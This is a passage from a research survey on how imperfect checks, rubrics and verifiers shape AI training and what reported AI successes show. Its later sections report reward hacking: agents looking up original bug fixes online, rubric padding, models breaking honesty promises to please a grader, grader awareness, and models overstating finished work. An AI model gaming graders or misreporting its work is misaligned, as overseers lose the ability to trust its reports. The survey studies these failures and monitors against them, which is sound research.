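Zhang and colleagues first have four stronger models answer the original question and extract the key points from their answers. A model then writes a scenario that can be resolved only by reasoning to one or two of those points. In the testosterone case, a sports doctor finds an unusually high level in an Olympic powerlifter. A model writes the criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with one from the model in training and looking for what the weaker answer lacks. Ten of the 13 criteria for the new question separated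 some of the four sampled answers from others. A final filter keeps only questions on which the model's pass rate is between 20 and 50 per cent.

They also try to include in each criterion the knowledge needed to grade it. A judge can easily confirm that an answer "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". If the criterion asks only for a scientifically accurate explanation, the judge has to know what that explanation is. Judges agreed with a reference judge more often on criteria that included this knowledge, with an average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.72, compared with 0.61 on those that didn't. The 0.61 comes from only 59 criteria, although all four judges showed the same pattern.

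QUBRIC raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, from 71.0 to 76.5. When the researchers trained with rubrics for the original questions, the score fell to 68.6, so rubrics alone do not explain the gain. The model's average score on tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, which the training did not cover, rose from 56.4 to 62.7. A judge model marked the legal and moral answers, but the narrative test has an answer key, and its score still rose by about four points. Each result comes from a single run. The model also became slightly worse at following exact formatting instructions.

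On 100 verdicts that people also examined, five judge models agreed with the people 75 to 86 per cent of the time. Their errors mostly went one way, though the direction differed between judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 made 25 errors, all of them accepting answers that should have failed, while 13 of Claude Sonnet 4's 14 errors were rejections of answers that should have passed. A model trained with such a judge may learn to exploit its bias.

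QUBRIC also needs stronger models to supply the key points. This is a reasonable way to improve a small model, but the developer of the strongest model has no better one to use. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) instead turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. The model then practises choosing good answers, which may be easier than writing them. If so, the model could perhaps judge answers itself.

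### When a model can improve by checking itself

How much better a model is at recognising good answers than at producing them is called its generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers that a model f writes. A verifier g scores those answers, and a filter w keeps the ones with high scores. If f[w(g)] stands for the answers that remain, the gap is

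gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

For self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly. Acting as verifier, it accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, which leaves 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 64 per cent, so the gap is 24 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement, here 24/60, or 40 per cent. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, filtering would not improve accuracy and both gaps would be zero.

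They measured the gap on tasks with answer keys, sampling 128 answers per question. On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 percentage point for every Qwen-2 model they tested, including one that answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly. This makes sense, because a model that does not know a fact has little to check a guess against.

A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check, but Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had almost no gap on 4 × 4 puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter version solved only 8.8 per cent of them, and filtering its own answers added 17 points. A task can therefore be easy to verify in principle even when a particular model cannot verify it. On mathematics problems, the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the model, at least for some ways of asking it to judge an answer.

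Developers use a gap to improve a model by training it on the answers it accepted, then repeating the process. Song and colleagues found that on school mathematics problems the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The example above shows why, if we assume that the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer and that training works perfectly. After one round, the model writes only answers it would accept, and 64 per cent of them are right. When it filters these answers again, it accepts them all, including the 36 per cent that are wrong. Its accuracy has risen, but it can learn nothing more from its own verdicts. If the verdicts are noisy, reaching this point takes a few more rounds.

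The process can also remove good answers. In the example, the verifier rejected eight of the 40 right answers, and training makes those less likely. Song and colleagues observed this kind of loss of variety. After several rounds, the models were more likely to succeed within a few attempts but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. The researchers suggest that the models could not recognise unusual correct answers. This could be a serious problem for scientific work, since a verifier that recognises only familiar ideas may reject an important new one.

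### Improving the verifier along with the model

One way to keep a verifier ahead of the model it checks is to train the verifier too. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which a proof assistant cannot check directly.

Researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A score of 1 meant complete and rigorous, 0.5 meant sound with minor errors, and 0 meant fatally flawed. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

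The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it listed errors that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed errors were real and justified the score. Using its verdict in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so the figure is not independent.

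Next, they trained a model to write proofs and to grade each one honestly. Its reward, apart from a check on format, was

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The second term depends on whether the model's own score matches the verifier's and whether its analysis is sound. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0, while the same proof with an accurate description of its flaws earns 0.24. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns 1. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors.

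As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues produced these by using more computation on each proof. The verifier examined it many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

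Here many verdicts from the model are more reliable together than a single one, so the model can learn to reach in one attempt a result that previously took many. This avoids the stall in the simple example, where repeating the check added no information. This training still can't correct an error that the verifier misses every time.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own verifier.

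Proofs are a favourable case, though, because experts largely agree on whether a proof is valid, so their scores gave the verifier a sound starting point. DeepSeekMath-V2 made a slow and expensive check practical for training. The same procedure would be less trustworthy for research proposals, because experts would disagree about the initial scores.

### Comparing answers when nothing is correct

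Fiction can't be checked the way a proof can. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can still improve at writing it using only its own judgement. They first had models write several stories for the same prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. An outside judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and this preference grew stronger as the number of stories to choose from increased. This suggests that a generation-verification gap exists for fiction, but J, the true quality, is measured here only by another model's opinion.

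In training, a frozen copy of the original model acts as judge. It compares each story with the others in its group on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. For G stories, the reward of story i is the share of comparisons it wins:

R_i = (number of wins of story i) / (G − 1)

Eight stories make 28 pairs, and each pair has one winner, so the average is 3.5 wins per story. Since no story can win half a comparison, the stories can never all have the same reward on a single criterion. This avoids a problem with pass-or-fail rewards, which can give every story in a group the same reward and so provide no training signal. But it also forces a ranking when the differences between stories are trivial, so some of the signal may be noise.

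The researchers start with one criterion and add another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion has half the total weight and the older ones share the rest. They chose this schedule because the stories started to get worse overall after about 100 steps on a single criterion, even though their score on that criterion kept rising.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original 4-billion-parameter model 70.5 per cent of the time. This is the strongest evidence in the study because no model, including the training judge, was involved in the verdicts. Against an 8-billion-parameter model, the trained model won 40 per cent of comparisons, up from 12 per cent before training, but it still lost more often than it won.

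On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the full method won 73.9 per cent of comparisons with the original model, compared with 57.5 per cent for ordinary rubric rewards. A version that compared stories in pairs but did not add criteria gradually won 69.6 per cent, so most of the advantage over ordinary rubric rewards seems to come from comparing stories in pairs.

On HealthBench, the gradual schedule mattered more. The full method raised the original score by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for ordinary rubric rewards using the same kind of general criteria and 13.5 per cent for rubrics written for each question. But the researchers derived their 13 general criteria from HealthBench's own marking scheme, so the training was aimed at what the benchmark measures.

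Training continued to help for more than 1,000 steps, while the simpler methods levelled off within a few hundred. People still had to write the criteria. The judge was frozen, so progress will probably stop once the model's stories differ only in ways the judge can't detect.

It is hard to say whether such methods could work for scientific insight, because a developer needs to know J to calculate the gap. Song and colleagues had answer keys, and Motwani and colleagues could ask readers which story they liked. For a new research direction, J may be unknown for years, so a developer could not tell whether a model's choices among its own proposals were better than chance.

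### Does training on checkable work spill over?

If training on mathematics and code made models better at everything else, developers would need these substitutes much less. Toner, who raised this possibility, expects some habits that models learn in mathematics, such as noticing a mistake and going back, to be useful almost anywhere. Her best guess was that automatic grading would reach a few more areas, and that small, hand-made sets of examples would then be enough for good results in many others. She also warned that researchers cannot predict how far improvement on one task will carry over to another.

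There is good evidence that training a model on problems with checkable answers also improves it on related tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems. With reinforcement learning, its score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent on a programming benchmark and from 42.6 to 57.7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation, rose from 45.7 to 53.2. That average fell below 30 when they instead trained the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, so the training method clearly matters. The researchers scored all these tests by accuracy, so the results do not show whether the model became better at work without a definite answer.

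*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an experiment. All runs used the same 4-billion-parameter starting model, the same training algorithm and the same number of prompts (5,000). They differed only in the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The mixed-subject prompts were mostly science questions with known answers. MATH500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests programming, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's.

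| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

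Training on mathematics improved programming as much as training on conversation did, but it improved open-ended answers less. Its gain was 45 per cent of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71 per cent on Arena-Hard. Using more checkable questions did not seem to close this gap, since another model trained with an answer check on 46 times as many mixed-subject prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

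The comparison somewhat favours conversation training, because its reward model predicts human preferences, which are close to what these two benchmarks measure. But the mathematics run may overstate the spillover. The starting model had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so almost any reinforcement learning might have taught it to give orderly answers.

Zhang and colleagues instead started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Training it on mathematics left its average score on their legal, moral and narrative tests almost unchanged, at 56.1 compared with 56.4. Without a penalty for length, the average fell to 52.0, partly because the model's reasoning became so long that many answers were cut off. Another run rewarded the model for meeting formatting constraints that a program could check, and its score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts fell from 71.0 to 63.8.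 These results suggest that training on checkable tasks does little to improve open-ended work once a model has learned the basics of answering well. They do not settle the matter, because Yin and colleagues used a different model and different tests.

Yin and colleagues' findings also bear on Toner's guess that small sets of examples would be enough. About 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains in mathematics and programming, but open-ended answers kept improving as the researchers added more conversation prompts. For open-ended work, a small set may therefore produce only part of the possible improvement.

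All these experiments test short answers that a judge or an answer key can mark immediately. None measures whether the training also improves answers to questions like Toner's example of a proposed chemical synthesis, which has a definite answer that can only be found in a laboratory. They also don't test whether training on proofs makes a model better at choosing which problem to work on. The models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the companies that train the largest models publish little about their methods.

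There are only guesses, not measurements, of how much extra training a model needs when it practises on one task to improve at another. In a comment on an online forum, Jacob Pfau guessed that a model practising on olympiad problems would need 3 to 10 times as many samples to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs as it would if it trained on the comparison itself. Both of those tasks are in mathematics, and nobody has a comparable figure for judging which of two research programmes is more promising.

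## What does optimisation do to an imperfect check?

Most of the ideas that pass a check can be bad even if the check is usually right. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's ideas are good, and that a check passes 90 per cent of good ideas and 5 per cent of bad ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, 90 of the 100 good ones pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, which are false positives. So only about 15 per cent of the 585 ideas that pass are good.

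If g is the share of ideas that are good, s the chance that a good idea passes and f the chance that a bad one passes, then

share of passing ideas that are good = gs / (gs + (1 − g)f)

Sampling until an idea passes does not raise this share. It takes about 17 attempts on average, and the idea that passes still has only a 15 per cent chance of being good. A check that passed every good idea would raise the share only to 17 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 65 per cent. With a proof checker, the false positive rate is practically zero, so extra attempts can only help.

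A second check with the same error rates would raise the share to 77 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, but would leave it at 15 per cent if both made the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judge models can even make acceptance of wrong answers more likely when the judges share blind spots. For example, if each judge has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a convincing wrong answer, a majority of three judges will accept it 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven 75 per cent.

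### More attempts, more false positives

Extra attempts can also lower the share of accepted answers that are right, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a developer uses the same check on 100 problems and accepts the first answer to each that passes. The model gets half of its attempts right on the 50 easy problems and 1 per cent right on the 50 hard ones.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
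|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 4 |
| 5 | 47 | 14 |
| No limit | 55 | 45 |

Most easy problems get a passing answer within a few attempts. Passing answers found later come mainly from hard problems, where most answers that pass are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit here is five attempts, even ignoring the computation that more attempts would use.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer programs. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a benchmark whose tests miss some errors, then checked the programs that passed against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. When the researchers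 penalised wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models. The models are now old, and a minority of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect, but the argument applies to any check that lets some errors through.

Similarly, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic marking gave higher scores than manual marking regardless of the number of samples, and that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

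*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, which reduces the benefit of using a better model. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, because stronger models also produce more right answers, which can more than offset the extra wrong answers that pass. On a problem where good answers stay rare, nothing offsets them. For example, if only 1 per cent of ideas are good and the share of bad ideas that pass rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the share of passing ideas that are good falls from 15 to about 4 per cent.

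### The optimiser's curse

A developer using best-of-n keeps the idea with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this score will overstate the idea's value on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. This happens because choosing the highest score favours ideas whose errors happened to be positive. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes an example in which every option is worth zero and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is about 0.85 on average, and the highest of 30 is about 2.

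Real options differ in value, so a high score is partly deserved. Suppose that quality varies around an average μ with variance s², and that each score S is the quality plus an independent error with an average of zero and variance e². If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected quality of an idea with score S is

μ + (S − μ) × s² / (s² + e²)

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. If an idea scores 10 points above average, its quality and its error together account for those 10 points, and since both vary in the same way, each contributes 5 on average. The same holds for the winner, because the other ideas' scores give no further information about its quality.

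More attempts still find better ideas in this case. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of 16 ideas is on average 2.5 above the mean in score and 1.25 above it in quality. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. But the errors make the search much less efficient. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes the correlation between score and quality as an exchange rate between computing power and capability. When quality and error have equal variances, the correlation is about 0.71, and the developer would need to generate roughly 3,000 ideas to match what a perfect check achieves with 100.

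To correct for this, Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each score towards the average before choosing. This can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose research proposals have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A speculative proposal scores 80, with a typical error of 20, and a conventional one scores 70, with a typical error of 5. After shrinking, the speculative proposal has an expected quality of 56 and the conventional one 66. The correction requires knowing how much proposals vary in quality and how large the errors are. One reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that it is not obvious what to assume. For a new kind of research, there may be no past results from which to estimate these quantities.

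*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the winner's curse in models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on these than on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 test questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

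After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of new versions were real improvements, which makes the curse worse. If a rewrite does harm equal to the typical measurement error, the loop will still accept it about 16 per cent of the time, and an accepted rewrite will appear, on average, to have helped by about half that error. Hu and Tang could remove the average bias from the reported improvement by testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Larger test sets led to better instructions on a question-sorting task but not on school mathematics.

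### When the errors have heavy tails

The halving rule depends on errors being normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. Among errors at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 per cent are at least five above it. A very high score is therefore more likely to come from good quality plus a moderately lucky error than from an enormous error alone.

Enormous errors are much more common with a heavy-tailed distribution. As a crude example, suppose quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each idea's score equals its quality, except that one idea in 10,000 triggers a flaw in the check and scores 100 regardless of its quality.

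| Ideas sampled | Chance that the winner hit the flaw | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

The errors here have the same variance as the quality, as in the halving example, but they are concentrated in a few ideas. The check would probably look perfect in a test on 100 ideas, yet the top-scoring idea out of 100,000 would be no better than average. In the halving example, the top-scoring idea out of 100,000 would have an expected quality of about 3.1.

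Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives an expected quality no better than average. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising. They examined two reward models of the kind used in RLHF and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for inputs with extreme scores also found little.

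That is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably depend on quality. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post on the same mathematics, describes a check that makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ideas and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then all go to mediocre ideas with lucky errors, so beyond a certain point stricter selection stops finding excellent ones. A commenter on the post adds that an expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may fail completely on one that a very capable system has designed to manipulate the reader. The expert's record on ordinary proposals would not reveal this weakness.

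In a synthetic experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, the correlation between score and quality was about 0.50. The normal model predicts that choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates would then achieve about half the gain that a perfect verifier would give. It achieved only about 32 per cent of that gain, because some candidates had features that the verifier overrated.

Training can go past the best point in the same way. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced the term "overoptimisation" for this. As Kwa and colleagues recount, performance on the true goal started to fall when training on a flawed reward moved a model too far from its starting point. Developers often penalise such movement, but Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty gives no guarantee when rewards are heavy-tailed, because a model can greatly raise its average reward by very occasionally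 producing outputs with extremely high rewards while otherwise hardly changing.

### Training against tests and rubrics

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy without doing the work the proxy was meant to measure. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward hacking makes a model worse. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers make up p(1 − q) of the total, but the reward depends only on p. If p rises from 50 to 60 per cent while q rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the reward goes up by a fifth while correct answers fall from 45 to 42 per cent. The errors can also compound, because the more accepted errors a model produces, the more they influence the next update.

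*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the damage from training on an imperfect check, in a setting where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. The researchers trained models on degraded versions of the exact check. In every repeat of the experiment, training on a version that accepted answers too readily led to a lower true reward than training on the exact check, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

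Software tests are a more practical example. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models trained agents to fix bugs in real software, rewarding them for passing the tests. Because the bugs came from public projects, an agent could sometimes find the original fix online. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. Even so, agents retrieved a solution in about 4 per cent of attempts, and 72 per cent of those attempts passed, compared with 60 per cent overall.

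The team then trained a model with a monitor that reviewed each attempt's commands, network access and edits and penalised suspicious shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

| Training | Passed the tests | Passed without a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 68.8% | 40.2% |
| Tests and monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% |

The model trained without the monitor looks better on test results alone, but it solved a third fewer tasks without a flagged shortcut. The second column probably overstates the monitored model's performance somewhat, because the same monitor penalised cheating during training and measured it at the end, so any cheating it can't detect counts as honest work.

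A judge can misapply a rubric's criteria, and the criteria can leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

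At regular points in training, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met. With the weak judge, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Both judges made similar mistakes, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely discussed the right topic.

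A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Panel members who had the rubric preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the original model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics rewarded things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent rewarded avoiding faults. The model could raise its score by adding material, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

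These results come from one training run per setting, and the panel consists of models that may share biases. The researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem. But the same models reversed their preference when given the rubric, so a misapplied rubric is unlikely to be the main explanation. The finding suggests that grading scientific work against a list of the features of good papers could reward a model for including those features in a bad one.

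### Learning what the grader wants

A model that learns to exploit one test may be harmless elsewhere, but it would be more worrying if training taught models to find out what any grader rewards and provide it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

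The early version's promise-breaking rate was 40 per cent when the documents said the grader rewarded completion and 24 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. A late version's rates were 87 and 9 per cent. The grader's influence also tended to grow across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, while comparisons that did not involve the grader changed much less. Because the copies differed only in the documents, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase the grader's influence. It does not show how common the behaviour is outside coding or in released models, which do receive safety training.

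Højmark and colleagues also collect reports on newer models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and its training reward fell when Anthropic altered its representation of the grader. This last result suggests that the representation helped the model to score well, though a model can notice a grader without cheating.

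In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes what this might look like to a user. He reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. In one small project to reproduce a published paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted that it hadn't. The problems were worst on large tasks that a program could not easily check.

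Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but some write-ups convinced the reviewer that the model had achieved things it had not. Greenblatt found that a reviewer's verdict could be a surprisingly poor measure of actual progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better.

He suspects that the problems arise mainly because models are trained on hard-to-check tasks with graders that reward the appearance of success. That fits the experiments above, but he could not observe how Anthropic trained the models, and he says it is often unclear whether a failure comes from misaligned behaviour or lack of ability. His account is one practitioner's testimony, based on unusually difficult tasks and long autonomous runs. He gave a 70 per cent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks by April 2027, and a 45 per cent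 chance that they would almost disappear. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking may be almost as hard as doing the work.

### Can the check keep up?

Developers can update a check as the model improves. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable, so the verifier has to develop with it. The Qwen team did this with their monitor. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examined new attempts, especially those that had passed, and the team added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. They also changed the judge for web pages. Judges that looked only at code and screenshots led the model to write longer and longer code, while one that clicked through the working page did not.

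Other studies support the case for better verifiers. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), separate verifier agents blocked most hacks, but most of these verifiers let more through when they could see that a program had passed the original tests. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) examined very long software tasks, which give agents hours to look for weaknesses. Agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but none earned a reward.

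These successes depended on someone being able to recognise cheating. A log shows when an agent opened the original fix, and a browser shows when a button doesn't work. Moya and colleagues prove that without such outside information, nobody can tell from the training record whether a verifier is accepting errors, because the prompts, answers and rewards would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. In their experiments, they audited some accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust the training. Accepted errors then fell and correct answers rose.

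Auditing a new scientific idea may require the experiment that the developer wanted to avoid. If good ideas are rare, the check must also reject almost all bad ones. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good and the check passes 90 per cent of good ideas. For at least half of the passing ideas to be good, it must pass no more than about 0.09 per cent of bad ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring error rates again whenever the model that produces the answers changes. Even if researchers had 3,000 of the new model's ideas known to be bad, a check this accurate would pass only about three of them, too few to estimate its error rate precisely.

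## What does a success show when the failures go unreported?

Readers of an AI announcement usually know less than the developer, because they see the ideas that passed a check but not how many failed. They lack the denominator, which is the total number of attempts behind a reported success. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announced solutions to open mathematical problems as "a numerator without a denominator". The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds that developers often leave out how much human help and computing a result took, and how much of it was already in the literature.

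### From one attempt to a news story

Selection starts within a single run, when a search program discards the attempts that score badly. People then choose which runs to report. Adamczewski and Bloom had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempt one problem six times, and it succeeded every time, at costs from $47 to $271. Someone who published only the cheapest run could truthfully report a cost of $47, though the average was about $159.

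Developers also choose which problems to announce. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that each solution reportedly cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500. If that were true and the failures cost as much as the successes, the average cost per solution, counting failures, would be up to $100,000. The rumour is poor evidence, but outsiders had little other information.

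Users add another layer of selection. If 10,000 scientists each ask a model for a hypothesis, those who get something remarkable are more likely to post about it than those who get nothing useful. Journalists then pick the most striking posts.

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems were listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website, but this could mean only that nobody had told Bloom of a solution. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that the model had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published. This literature search was still useful, because people had wasted effort on problems that others had solved.

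### When the denominator affects belief

Suppose that a worthless hypothesis has a 2 per cent chance of impressing an expert. If a system writes 200 worthless hypotheses, about four will impress the expert, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A report that describes only the best of the four may look just like a report of a real insight. The denominator helps to tell them apart. Let h be the share of all the system's hypotheses that impress the expert, and f the chance that a worthless one does. Even if every hypothesis were worthless, only a share f of them would be hits, so

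share of hits that are worthless ≤ f / h

With f at 2 per cent, four hits could mean very different things:

| Hypotheses written | Share that impressed the expert | Most false hits to expect | Largest expected share of false hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 4 | 100% |
| 40 | 10% | 0.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.2 | 5% |

Four hits are too few to estimate h precisely, and developers rarely know f. They could measure f by secretly including some hypotheses known to be worthless in the set the expert reads.

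A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, so a proof it accepts can be trusted however many other attempts failed. The number of failures affects only estimates of how capable the system is and how much its results cost. When a claim is hard to check, the number of failures also affects whether to believe it.

In its next release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof has passed Lean's check, and the theorem would still be true if the model had failed on every other problem.

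This time the number of problems attempted was available. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts it at about 4,000, so the model produced something to report on 9.3 per cent of them (372 problems). OpenAI counted 63 per cent of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 5.9 per cent of the 4,000. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 per cent. Both rates could be accurate, because a success rate depends on which problems are in the denominator.

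Counting failed attempts also raises the estimated cost of each result. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000. There were about 11 problems for each one with a reported result, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per reported result. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure and presumably cost more.

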